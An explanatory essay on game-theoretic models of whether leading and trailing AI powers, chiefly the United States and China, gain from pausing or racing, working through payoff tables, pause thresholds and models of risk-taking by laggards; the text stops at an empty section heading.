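# Why leading and trailing AI powers face different incentives to accept restraint

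## What it means to lead or trail in AI, and why restraint weighs differently

The United States and China have the two most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) industries in the world, and the United States is ahead, judged by what the best systems can do. The *leader* is the state that is ahead in the capability that matters to the competition, and the *laggard* is the state that is behind but still close enough to compete.

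*Restraint* means any limit on developing or deploying advanced AI, whether agreed with others or adopted alone. People propose it because very capable systems might escape human control or put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. Those harms could fall on leading and trailing powers alike, but restraint can also change the balance between them. Two governments that agree completely about the danger can still want opposite things from the same proposal because one of them is ahead.

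### What the states compete for

Much of the competition is over *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China build them by training software on huge amounts of data. This takes large numbers of specialised chips, whose processing power is called *compute*. The United States has more compute than China. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), attributes much of the earlier American lead to chips, data and the money to train at the largest scale.

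Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are further off, and nobody has verifiably built either. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. Superintelligence would greatly exceed human performance in nearly all such fields. According to the paper, the first state to reach AGI might gain new markets, strategic leverage, military advantage and influence over technical standards. The paper cites estimates that put the economic value of AI as high as $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide.

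Governments have said openly that they want to lead in AI. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House set "global dominance" as the goal, arguing that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards and gain the economic and military benefits. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that announcement.

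How much a lead in AI is worth depends partly on whether AI development is really a race. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* describes a "definite" race as one with a clear finish line and permanent effects, where positions before the end don't matter. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI is not like this because knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often speeds up the follower too. Their strongest example is o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and said little about its methods, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

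That is good evidence about ideas but weaker evidence about hardware. Arbel and Tokson name extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making advanced chips, as a field where leads have lasted for decades, and compute depends on those chips. They also acknowledge that an AI system good enough to improve itself could create a lasting lead, though they expect diminishing returns to limit the effect. If leads in AI last only months, a state gives up little by slowing down, but if they can become permanent, it matters a great deal who is ahead when the slowdown starts.

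### What restraint can mean

A *pause* stops development for a time. A *freeze* holds each side at its present level. A *common cap* sets one ceiling for every state, so a state already at the ceiling must stop while a state below it may keep advancing. A *slower pace* lets development continue at less than full speed.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, put several of these on a single scale. Each player in their model picks a speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed rate between the two, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the most advanced player is ahead of it. A pause therefore does not make anyone safe at once, because systems that have already got ahead of safety research stay dangerous until it catches up. Under their "pacing" strategy, the leading player races until it is a chosen distance ahead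 of safety research, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the trailing player races the whole time. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, prompted by a call from Anthropic's chief executive in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Proposals also differ in what triggers a limit and what ends it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* describes a narrower version, in which a coordinated slowdown of only the most capable systems would be triggered by agreed risk thresholds and verified among the few actors able to build them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, went further and published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development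 can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

### The race as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The *players* are those making the choices, here two states, and a *payoff* is how much a player values an outcome. In the table below, each state either holds back or races. The first number in each cell is State 1's payoff and the second is State 2's, from 4 for the outcome a state likes best down to 1 for the one it likes least.

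| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State 1 races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. In both cases, racing is State 1's *best response*, the choice that gives it the most given what State 2 does. Because racing is best whatever State 2 does, it is a *dominant strategy*. State 2 has the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

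The mutual race is also an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be a bad outcome. A game with this order of payoffs is called a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, first tried such a game on colleagues in 1950, for a hundred rounds in a row.

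If each state instead values mutual restraint at 4 and racing alone at 3, with the other payoffs unchanged, holding back becomes the best response to a rival that holds back. Racing remains the best response to a rival that races. There are now two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both states prefer mutual restraint. This is an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt. According to W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, the main obstacle in such a game is a lack of trust, since neither player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates.

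Trust can still be hard to establish. In the hunting story, two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0, and anyone who hunts a hare gets 3. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so he goes for the hare.

Abraham and colleagues give a formula for determining which of these games describes AI. Each country values arriving first at *A* and arriving second at *B*. If one country is careful and the other hurries, the careful one arrives first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country hurries, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents catastrophe. Hurrying against a careful rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses it *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and an assurance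 game if the loss is larger.

Suppose, for illustration, that first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and that a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating a hurrying one. Two careful countries can each expect 6. A country that hurries alone can expect 8, minus the loss both countries bear from the risk of catastrophe. If that loss is 1, the hurrying country can expect 7, so hurrying is the better choice. If the catastrophe is worse and the loss is 3, it can expect only 5, so it should stay careful as long as its rival does. The American analyst Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a bleaker prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He also finds that adding catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

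All the tables so far use the same numbers for both states, but real states can differ on every number. Abraham and colleagues suggest that later work add unequal payoffs. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article that applied the prisoner's dilemma to relations between states, found that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, when exploiting the other state gains little, when mutual cooperation brings large benefits and mutual conflict does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. A leader and a laggard could easily disagree about all of these.

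One unwilling player is also enough to prevent mutual restraint. Suppose the leader has the payoffs of the assurance game and the laggard those of the prisoner's dilemma. The laggard races whatever the leader does. The leader would prefer to hold back if the laggard did too, but it expects the laggard to race and would rather race than be the only one to stop, so it races as well. The same holds with the roles reversed. Any analysis of the race therefore has to consider separately whether each state has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

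### Relative gains

A state's payoff also depends on whether it cares about *absolute gains*, being better off than before, or *relative gains*, gaining more than its rival.

If an agreement adds 10 points to one state's strength and 6 to its rival's, both should sign if they care only about absolute gains. If they care only about relative strength, the state that gains 6 should refuse, because it falls 4 points further behind. Most states presumably care about both. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this by defining a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a rivalry weight. The state that gains 6 values the agreement at 6 − 10ψ, so it signs if ψ is below 0.6 and refuses if ψ is above. If ψ is 1, one state's gain in security is the other's loss, so no agreement can make both more secure.

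The same paper concludes that states will reduce safety work to the bare minimum. That conclusion depends heavily on the formula, which includes only capability. Under the formula taken literally, with a weight of 1, the ruin of both states would even count as an improvement for the laggard, since its deficit would be gone. Relative gains are only part of what states want, so the harm from a disaster that hits everyone has to be counted separately.

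The Open University's *Relative gains*, part of a course on China and the United States, gives two reasons why a state might turn down a deal that would make it stronger. Both come from the realist school of international relations, which holds that states must look after their own security because no higher authority will. The first is that a rival may one day use the strength it gains from the deal against the state. The second is that a lopsided relationship can leave the state dependent on something the other side can withhold. The course's example is oil, but advanced chips would also fit.

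Realists can overstate the concern about relative gains. Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that this concern does obstruct cooperation between two actors, but matters much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. The contest between the United States and China is about as close to the two-actor case as world politics gets, so the concern applies to them. It may matter less if their game is not a prisoner's dilemma, which depends on how large both states think the shared danger is.

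### Two claims about who gains

One claim is that restraint suits the leader. If both sides stop, the leader keeps its lead and avoids the danger, while the laggard's disadvantage becomes lasting. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, describe a leader that may pause "from a position of strength" and a laggard tempted to cut corners to close the gap. The Australian Institute of International Affairs similarly asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. China's public position gives the claim some support. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) describes that position as leaning towards openness rather than restraint, although China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023.

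The rival claim is that restraint benefits the trailing power, because it stops the leader from pulling away in a race the leader expected to win. American opponents of a pause often make similar arguments. Vice President Vance has worried that a country that stops to work on safety could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, saying that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

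Both of those warnings are about America stopping alone. Stopping alone is a bad idea for either state in both of the games above, whoever is ahead, so the warnings don't show who gains when both stop. For restraint that both sides observe, the two claims differ mainly over what would happen without it. A freeze protects the leader if the gap would have narrowed, and the laggard if it would have widened. The two governments may also forecast differently. A leader sure that it is pulling away and a laggard sure that it is catching up would each see a freeze as a loss, and both would refuse it. The following sections examine when each claim holds.

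A state can also lead on one measure of AI and trail on another. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports Microsoft's November 2025 estimate that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans use AI, compared with 15.4 percent in China. The United States is well ahead by that measure, but China has more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million.

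## A model in which the leader would pause and the laggard would not

Roussel and colleagues modeled a race to superintelligence between two states. In their model, whenever only one state is unwilling to hold back, it is the laggard. The states want the same things, would suffer equally from a catastrophe, and differ only in their chances of winning.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. The derivations contain a couple of misprints, but the final formulas follow from the assumptions.

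### What goes into the model

Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. Five quantities then determine how well each can expect to do.

- The **capability gap**, Δ, is the leader's advantage, combining such things as compute, research progress and GDP. It is 0 at parity and has no upper limit.
- The **winner's advantage**, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*. If *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing, and if *W* is 0.7 it still gets 0.3, because some of the benefits spill over.
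- The **cost of lost control**, *C*, uses the same scale. If *C* is 2, an uncontrolled superintelligence is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- **Technological uncertainty**, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about whether and how superintelligence can be built. When σ is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory. When it is large, the race is closer to a coin toss.
- **Safety**, *s*, is the chance that the winner keeps control of what it has built. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

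*C* is the unusual term in this model. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains that a missile or a cyberweapon mainly harms the adversary, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its developer as well. In most models of arms races, the harm a weapon does to its owner also cannot exceed the value of winning. In this model it can, which makes racing look worse than it otherwise would.

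### How racing changes the odds

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is the constant 2.718. This is a logistic curve, and only the ratio of the gap to the uncertainty matters. At parity *P* is one half. If the gap equals σ, *P* is 0.73, and if it is three times σ, *P* is 0.95.

A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Its chance of winning rises from *P* to

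*P*ᴿ = *P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*)e^(−*B*)).

That has the same effect as moving the gap by 0.15 in favour of the racing state. With σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, if only the leader races, the gap is effectively 0.25 and the leader has a 92 percent chance of winning. If only the laggard races, the leader's advantage of 0.1 becomes a deficit of 0.05 and its chance falls to 38 percent. If both race, the boosts cancel and the leader's chance is 73 percent, the same as if neither raced.

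So 0.15 represents both the danger of racing and the speed gained by racing. This keeps the model simple, but there is no particular reason for the two to be equal.

Each state's expected payoff is then

EU = Pr(it wins) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + Pr(it loses) × [*s*ʳ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ʳ)*C*],

where *s* is its own safety level and *s*ʳ is its rival's. Only the winner's safety level ever counts, because the race ends when somebody succeeds. With *W* = 1 and *C* = 2, a careful winner gets 1. A winner that raced can expect 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55. Losing to a careful rival gives 0, and losing to a rival that raced gives −0.3.

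### Deriving a threshold

For each state there is some value of *C* above which it would rather pause than race. To find the leader's, suppose the laggard is pausing. If the leader pauses too, it expects

*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *W*).

If it races, it expects

*P*ᴿ[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *P*ᴿ)(1 − *W*).

Subtract 1 − *W*, the value of losing safely, from both. Pausing leaves *PW*, and racing leaves *P*ᴿ*W* − *P*ᴿ(1 − *s*)(1 + *C*). Pausing is therefore at least as good when

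*P*ᴿ(1 − *s*)(1 + *C*) ≥ (*P*ᴿ − *P*)*W*.

The left side is the harm from racing. It multiplies the chance that the state wins and then loses control by everything it would lose, which is the prize of 1 as well as *C*. The right side is the gain from racing, the extra chance of winning multiplied by what winning adds. Dividing by *P*ᴿ(1 − *s*) and subtracting 1 gives

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*/*P*ᴿ)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

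Since 1 − *P*/*P*ᴿ equals (1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*B*)), this becomes the formula in the top row of the table below.

In the example with a gap of 0.1, racing raises the leader's chance of winning by 19 percentage points and creates a 13.9 percent chance of catastrophe. The gain and the risk balance when *C* is 0.39. For the laggard, racing raises the chance of winning by 35 points, from 27 to 62 percent, and creates a 9.3 percent chance of catastrophe. These balance only when *C* is 2.79.

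The laggard gains more from racing because its starting chance of winning is poor and the boost carries it past the leader. Its racing is also less dangerous, because a laggard that races still loses fairly often, and in this model a loser never finishes its unsafe system.

Each state has two thresholds, one for when its rival pauses and one for when its rival races, so there are four in total. *P* is the leader's chance throughout, and the numbers are for *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

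| A state should pause if *C* is at least | Formula | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, when the laggard pauses | *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 | 0.39 | below 0 |
| Laggard, when the leader pauses | *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Leader, when the laggard races | *sW*(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 | 4.31 | below 0 |
| Laggard, when the leader races | *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 | 13.4 | 17.8 |

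The leader's and laggard's formulas are identical, except that the leader's contain 1 − *P* where the laggard's contain *P*. A bigger lead raises *P*, which makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing.

### The four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds", according to which outcomes are stable.

In *Safe Harmony*, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome, because both states fear catastrophe too much to race. In *Trust*, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in an assurance game. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In *Preemption*, a mutual race is the only stable outcome. Preemption includes prisoner's dilemmas as well as other games.

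With a gap of 0.1, both states race if *C* is below 0.39. Between 0.39 and 2.79, the leader would match a pause but the laggard wouldn't, so both still race. Between 2.79 and 4.31, they are in Trust. Above 4.31, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, the laggard prefers to join it, and the result is Safe Harmony. No value of *C* produces Subversion at this gap, because the laggard becomes willing to join a pause at a lower *C* than the leader needs to pause alone.

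### A small lead

Now set *C* at 2, in the middle of the range where the two states disagree. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.19, 0.34 |
| **Leader races** | 0.51, −0.20 | 0.32, −0.07 |

In the top right cell, for example, the laggard wins 62 percent of the time and expects 0.55 when it wins, so its expected payoff is 0.34. The leader gets 1 when it wins, which happens the other 38 percent of the time, and −0.3 when it loses, so its expected payoff is 0.19.

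The leader does better by pausing if the laggard pauses (0.73 against 0.51) and by racing if the laggard races (0.32 against 0.19), so it has the payoffs of an assurance game. The laggard has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, because it does better by racing whether the leader pauses (0.34 against 0.27) or races (−0.07 against −0.20). The leader knows that the laggard will race, so it races too, and they end up in the bottom right cell although both would prefer the top left.

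The laggard is acting rationally, and it gives catastrophe the same weight, *C*, as the leader does. It is also only mildly opposed to a pause. It would gain just 0.07 by cheating, while the leader gains 0.41 from a mutual pause instead of a mutual race, so the leader could pay the laggard to comply.

### A larger lead

If the gap is 0.3, the leader wins 95 percent of the time when both states make the same choice. With *C* still at 2, the payoffs become:

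| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.76, 0.10 |
| **Leader races** | 0.54, −0.29 | 0.51, −0.26 |

The leader now pauses whatever the laggard does. It has so little to gain from racing that it would pause even if *C* were zero. If the laggard races, racing too would raise the leader's chance of winning from 82 to 95 percent, but a 15 percent chance of losing control of the prize would cancel out that gain.

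The laggard still races, which raises its chance of winning from about 5 percent to 18 percent. It pauses only if *C* is above 3.9. The laggard prefers this outcome, called Subversion, to a mutual pause. The leader does not, but it has no better reply.

This part of the model fits the real world badly. *The Selfish Moratorium* acknowledges that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more advantages than disadvantages in racing. In the model, a leader this far ahead would pause however little it feared catastrophe, so a low *C* can't explain why the United States hasn't paused. Its lead may be smaller relative to the uncertainty, or pausing may have greater disadvantages than the model allows for.

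The outcome also depends on the size of the lead. With these settings, both states' thresholds for matching a pause are 1.59 at exact parity, so if *C* is 2 they are in Trust. Once the gap passes about 0.03, the laggard would no longer match a pause and Trust becomes Preemption, which lasts until a gap of about 0.17, where Subversion begins. A small lead can therefore be worse for restraint than none, which Roussel and colleagues obscure by saying that Preemption dominates near parity, where the temptation to sprint is greatest.

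### How much depends on the settings

The paper maps its four worlds for three combinations of *W* and σ, and the same gap and *C* can fall in a different world under each. With a gap of 0.1 and *C* at 2, the two states are in Preemption when *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1, and the laggard's threshold for matching a pause is 2.79. Raising σ to 0.2 halves the boost from racing and lowers that threshold to 1.19. The leader also becomes willing to pause even if the laggard races, which puts the two states in Safe Harmony. If σ stays at 0.1 but *W* falls to 0.7, the laggard's threshold is 1.65 and the two states are in Trust.

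The directions of these effects make sense, since a state is less tempted to sprint if sprinting may not work or if coming second is tolerable. But nobody can measure σ, and doubling it changes the model's outcome from an unavoidable race to a voluntary pause, so the thresholds should not be treated as actual values of *C* for Washington or Beijing. The more dependable result is that, for any positive gap, the laggard needs a higher *C* than the leader before it will pause.

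### Models that treat the two sides alike

A model with identical states can't produce a leader that would pause and a laggard that would not. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first, so both always face the same game. They suggest adding unequal payoffs, which would arise if countries valued first place differently or if some could push more of the risk onto others. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states assign the same value to any given outcome, and only the odds differ.

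The two models also rest on different assumptions about danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries suffer the full harm of a catastrophe if either one hurries, even if the careful one finishes first. Once a rival is hurrying, caution achieves nothing, so hurrying is always the best reply. Roussel and colleagues assume that a careful leader prevents the catastrophe by finishing first, which is why it may pause alone. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on where the danger comes from. If the main threat is the first superintelligence escaping control, it matters who finishes first. If the main threat is war between great powers, which Abraham and colleagues also count, a race could cause it before anyone finishes.

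Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. They start from the usual case for racing, which is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they reply, a rival might go to war to prevent it, losing control of it would be ruinous, and whoever commanded it could overthrow their own government. Both states should therefore prefer mutual restraint by a wide margin. They value it at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0, with the same numbers for both states. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice even against a racing rival and contradicts their text.)

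They don't claim that fear of extinction is enough by itself. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. The United States builds if it considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control. They hope that neither state will build if each can be sure the other won't, so they recommend ways to verify that a rival is keeping its word.

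The Roussel model gives the same result at parity. With *C* at 2, each state gets 0.50 from a mutual pause, 0.45 from racing alone, about 0.13 from a mutual race and −0.06 from pausing alone. Both states are then in an assurance game, which good verification could solve. With a gap of 0.1 and the same *C*, verification would help only the leader. The laggard would race even with proof that the leader was pausing, so it would need a reward for pausing or a penalty for racing.

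This doesn't refute Katzke and Futerman, because their payoffs imply a much greater dislike of racing than a *C* of 2 does, and the laggard pauses too if *C* is high enough. But for both sides to pause, the danger has to be great enough to deter the side with more to gain from speed, so showing that the race is dangerous "for both sides" isn't enough.

Root's game between the United States and China begins with mutual sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, all of which make the competition worse. His abstract does not mention adding a capability gap or different payoffs for the two countries.

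The Roussel model leaves out sabotage. A laggard that can neither win the race nor stop it by agreement might try to damage the leader's data centres or steal its models. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The threat of sabotage could make a mutual pause more attractive to a leader, because a pause would reduce the risk of attack, but no one has added sabotage to this table.

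### A pause in which somebody still wins

The leader's willingness to pause depends heavily on what pausing means. Roussel and colleagues describe it as a temporary halt to maximise safety. In their formulas, however, one state still wins when both pause, and the odds are the same as before, so a mutual pause is worth 0.73 to a leader with a 73 percent chance of winning. The pause they model is therefore closer to careful development than to a halt.

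The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes instead that if neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens. Its game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes a threshold, which is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. This threshold is the same for a leader and a laggard, because a state that builds alone is certain to finish first. But according to a footnote, when the risk is low, the side more likely to win may prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause.

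Changing the Roussel model in the same way has the same effect. In this version, *C* is still 2 and the gap is still 0.1, but a state that pauses really stops and can't win, and the present situation is worth 0.2 to each side. The leader expects 0.32 from a mutual race, so it would rather race than have both sides stop, while the laggard expects −0.07 and would rather both stopped. The laggard is now the one that would welcome the agreement, though it might not keep it, because either side could still get 0.55 by cheating on a rival that stops.

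The claim that leaders want restraint and laggards don't is therefore about restraint that lets the leader go on to win, and it doesn't necessarily apply to a halt.

### What the model leaves out

The 15 percent risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of human extinction in these surveys are often around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of respondents see at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on that scale. The surveys estimate how badly AI might turn out, whereas the model's figure is meant to be the extra danger of racing instead of pausing, with the danger of pausing set at zero. If racing carried a 5 percent risk, and a correspondingly smaller boost, the laggard in the first example would need a *C* of 4.75 for racing to match a pause. At 30 percent, it would need only 1.32.

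The model also gives both states the same value of *C*, though two governments may judge the danger very differently. The paper argues that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, new safety institutes and the Bletchley Declaration. It also cites American polls, including a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw risks to humanity from AI. Much of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, but in the model the laggard's opinion matters most, because the leader is willing to pause long before the laggard is.

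The states in this model choose only once, whereas real states can watch each other and change course as the race goes on. Abraham and colleagues have a version with many rounds, in which countries also earn something from ordinary AI progress while they wait for AGI. Suppose that hurrying against a careful rival is worth a net gain of 1 if AGI arrives, and that each round has a 90 percent chance of ending without it. Mutual care is then stable if it earns each country just over 0.11 more per round than hurrying alone would. But care may well earn less, because faster development usually means better products to sell. Root found that repetition made matters worse in his game.

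The model also assumes that the race ends at the first success. A real laggard that loses might carry on and build its own unsafe system a year later. That would make its racing more dangerous than the model assumes and give it less reason to race. According to the author's reply to a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, if a loser's system can still cause a catastrophe, a mutual pause becomes the only stable outcome at high enough levels of risk.

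Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make pausing harder, and that uncertainty about who is ahead would make it easier. They also suggest a third option, between racing and pausing, in which a state keeps developing but spends more on safety. They haven't worked out any of these cases. They also don't model domestic politics, though they mention that an American party trying to hold the presidency every four years may make choices that hurt the country later.

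## How the size of the gap changes willingness to take risks

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wider gap always makes the laggard less willing to pause. Research on patent races suggests the opposite, because a firm that falls far enough behind may give up.

In a patent race, several firms pay for research and only the first to succeed gets the patent. Suppose the patent is worth 100 and staying in the race costs 20. A firm with an even chance of winning should stay in, because it can expect 50. A firm with a 10 percent chance can expect only 10, so it should quit, and then the leader has no reason to hurry.

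*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) cites the patent-race literature's finding that laggards get discouraged, but points out that the loser of a patent race loses little more than its research budget. Firms in patent-race models can't catch up by taking a risk that falls on everybody.

A state can't quit the AI race as easily as a firm can. If it quits, it still has to live with a rival that has the technology, and it may fear that more than the burden of continuing to compete. A large gap could therefore lead a trailing state either to accept its position or to take desperate risks.

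### Why a close race leaves no room for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

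A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity corresponds to the winner's advantage, *W*, in the Roussel model.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that the gap between them is Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard accepts defeat if

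(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety level at the gap divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), or at 1 if the gap is larger than enmity. With enmity at 0.8, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.75 and runs a 25 percent risk of disaster. A leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.25 and runs a 75 percent risk. At an exact tie, neither team takes any precautions and disaster is certain, although each would have had an expected payoff of 0.6 if both had been fully careful.

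In this model, the leader always wins, so all of the danger comes from the risks the leader takes. A laggard increases the danger just by being close, because the leader then takes more risks. When teams know one another's capabilities, adding more teams also increases the danger, since the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader.

### The laggard that gambles

In practice, laggards sometimes win, and states can wait for better knowledge before they deploy something dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, includes both possibilities. The full text is a November 2022 draft marked "preliminary", so its details could change, but the public abstract gives the same main result.

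Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. A round goes like this:

1. Each state waits or deploys. A state at level 2 may deploy a powerful level 2 version of the technology or a weaker level 1 version that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only the level 1 version.
2. The state with the more powerful version goes first, and a coin toss decides if the versions are equal. An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. If it achieves nothing, the other state's attempt follows.
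3. If the race is still open, each state has a fixed chance of moving up one knowledge level before the next round.

At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. Waiting can therefore lead to a safe victory, but the rival may win first. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states. Enmity, *e*, is below 1, so even a bitter rival would rather lose than cause a disaster.

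In an example with invented numbers, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and both learn very slowly, so a laggard that waits will almost certainly lose. If the laggard deploys, it has a 20 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise nothing happens.

With enmity at 0.8, waiting is worth about −0.8 to the laggard. A single attempt has a 20 percent chance of victory (worth 0), a 20 percent chance of disaster (worth −1) and a 60 percent chance of neither, after which the laggard is defeated (worth −0.8). The attempt is therefore worth −0.68, so the laggard gambles. With enmity at 0.4, the attempt is worth −0.44 and waiting is worth −0.4, so it waits. As a rule of thumb, gambling is better than waiting if enmity multiplied by the chance that the attempt ends the race, in victory or disaster, is greater than the chance of disaster. If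 the laggard had only a 4 percent chance of winning, it would wait even with enmity at 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.24 is less than 0.2.

If the laggard catches up to level 2, it can deploy the level 1 version more safely, with a 38 percent chance of winning and a 2 percent chance of disaster, compared with 39 percent and 20 percent for the level 2 version. With enmity at 0.8, two tied states can both settle on the safer version, and the race ends in disaster about 5 percent of the time. While the laggard is still behind and gambling, the leader prefers the level 2 version because it goes first, and the overall risk of disaster is about 37 percent.

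In Stafford and colleagues' main result, a capable laggard with high enmity cuts corners while it is behind, so the shared risk falls when it catches up. A laggard with less enmity or less capability doesn't cut corners until it has caught up, so catching up increases the risk, though only slightly in the example with enmity at 0.4. They prove this only under certain conditions, including that learning is either slow enough or fast enough, but their numerical calculations show the same pattern more widely.

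The laggard can be the first to hold back, but in the Roussel model it is the last. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and the two states start a level apart. If the most powerful version available to each state has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back while the leader deploys a safer version. Above 20 percent, the leader can hold back too. The laggard stops first because it has no safer version to fall back on, whereas in the Roussel model racing is equally unsafe for both states.

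The same example shows how safety research can backfire. Reducing the danger from 21 to 16 percent would lead both states to deploy a system that neither would have deployed before.

For other countries, the model suggests that a dangerous gap becomes safer if the laggard catches up or if the leader gets so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of recommending either. Reducing enmity is a safer choice because it never increases the risk in their model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a pact in which the leader shares knowledge with a laggard that agrees not to race.

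### What each side knows about the gap

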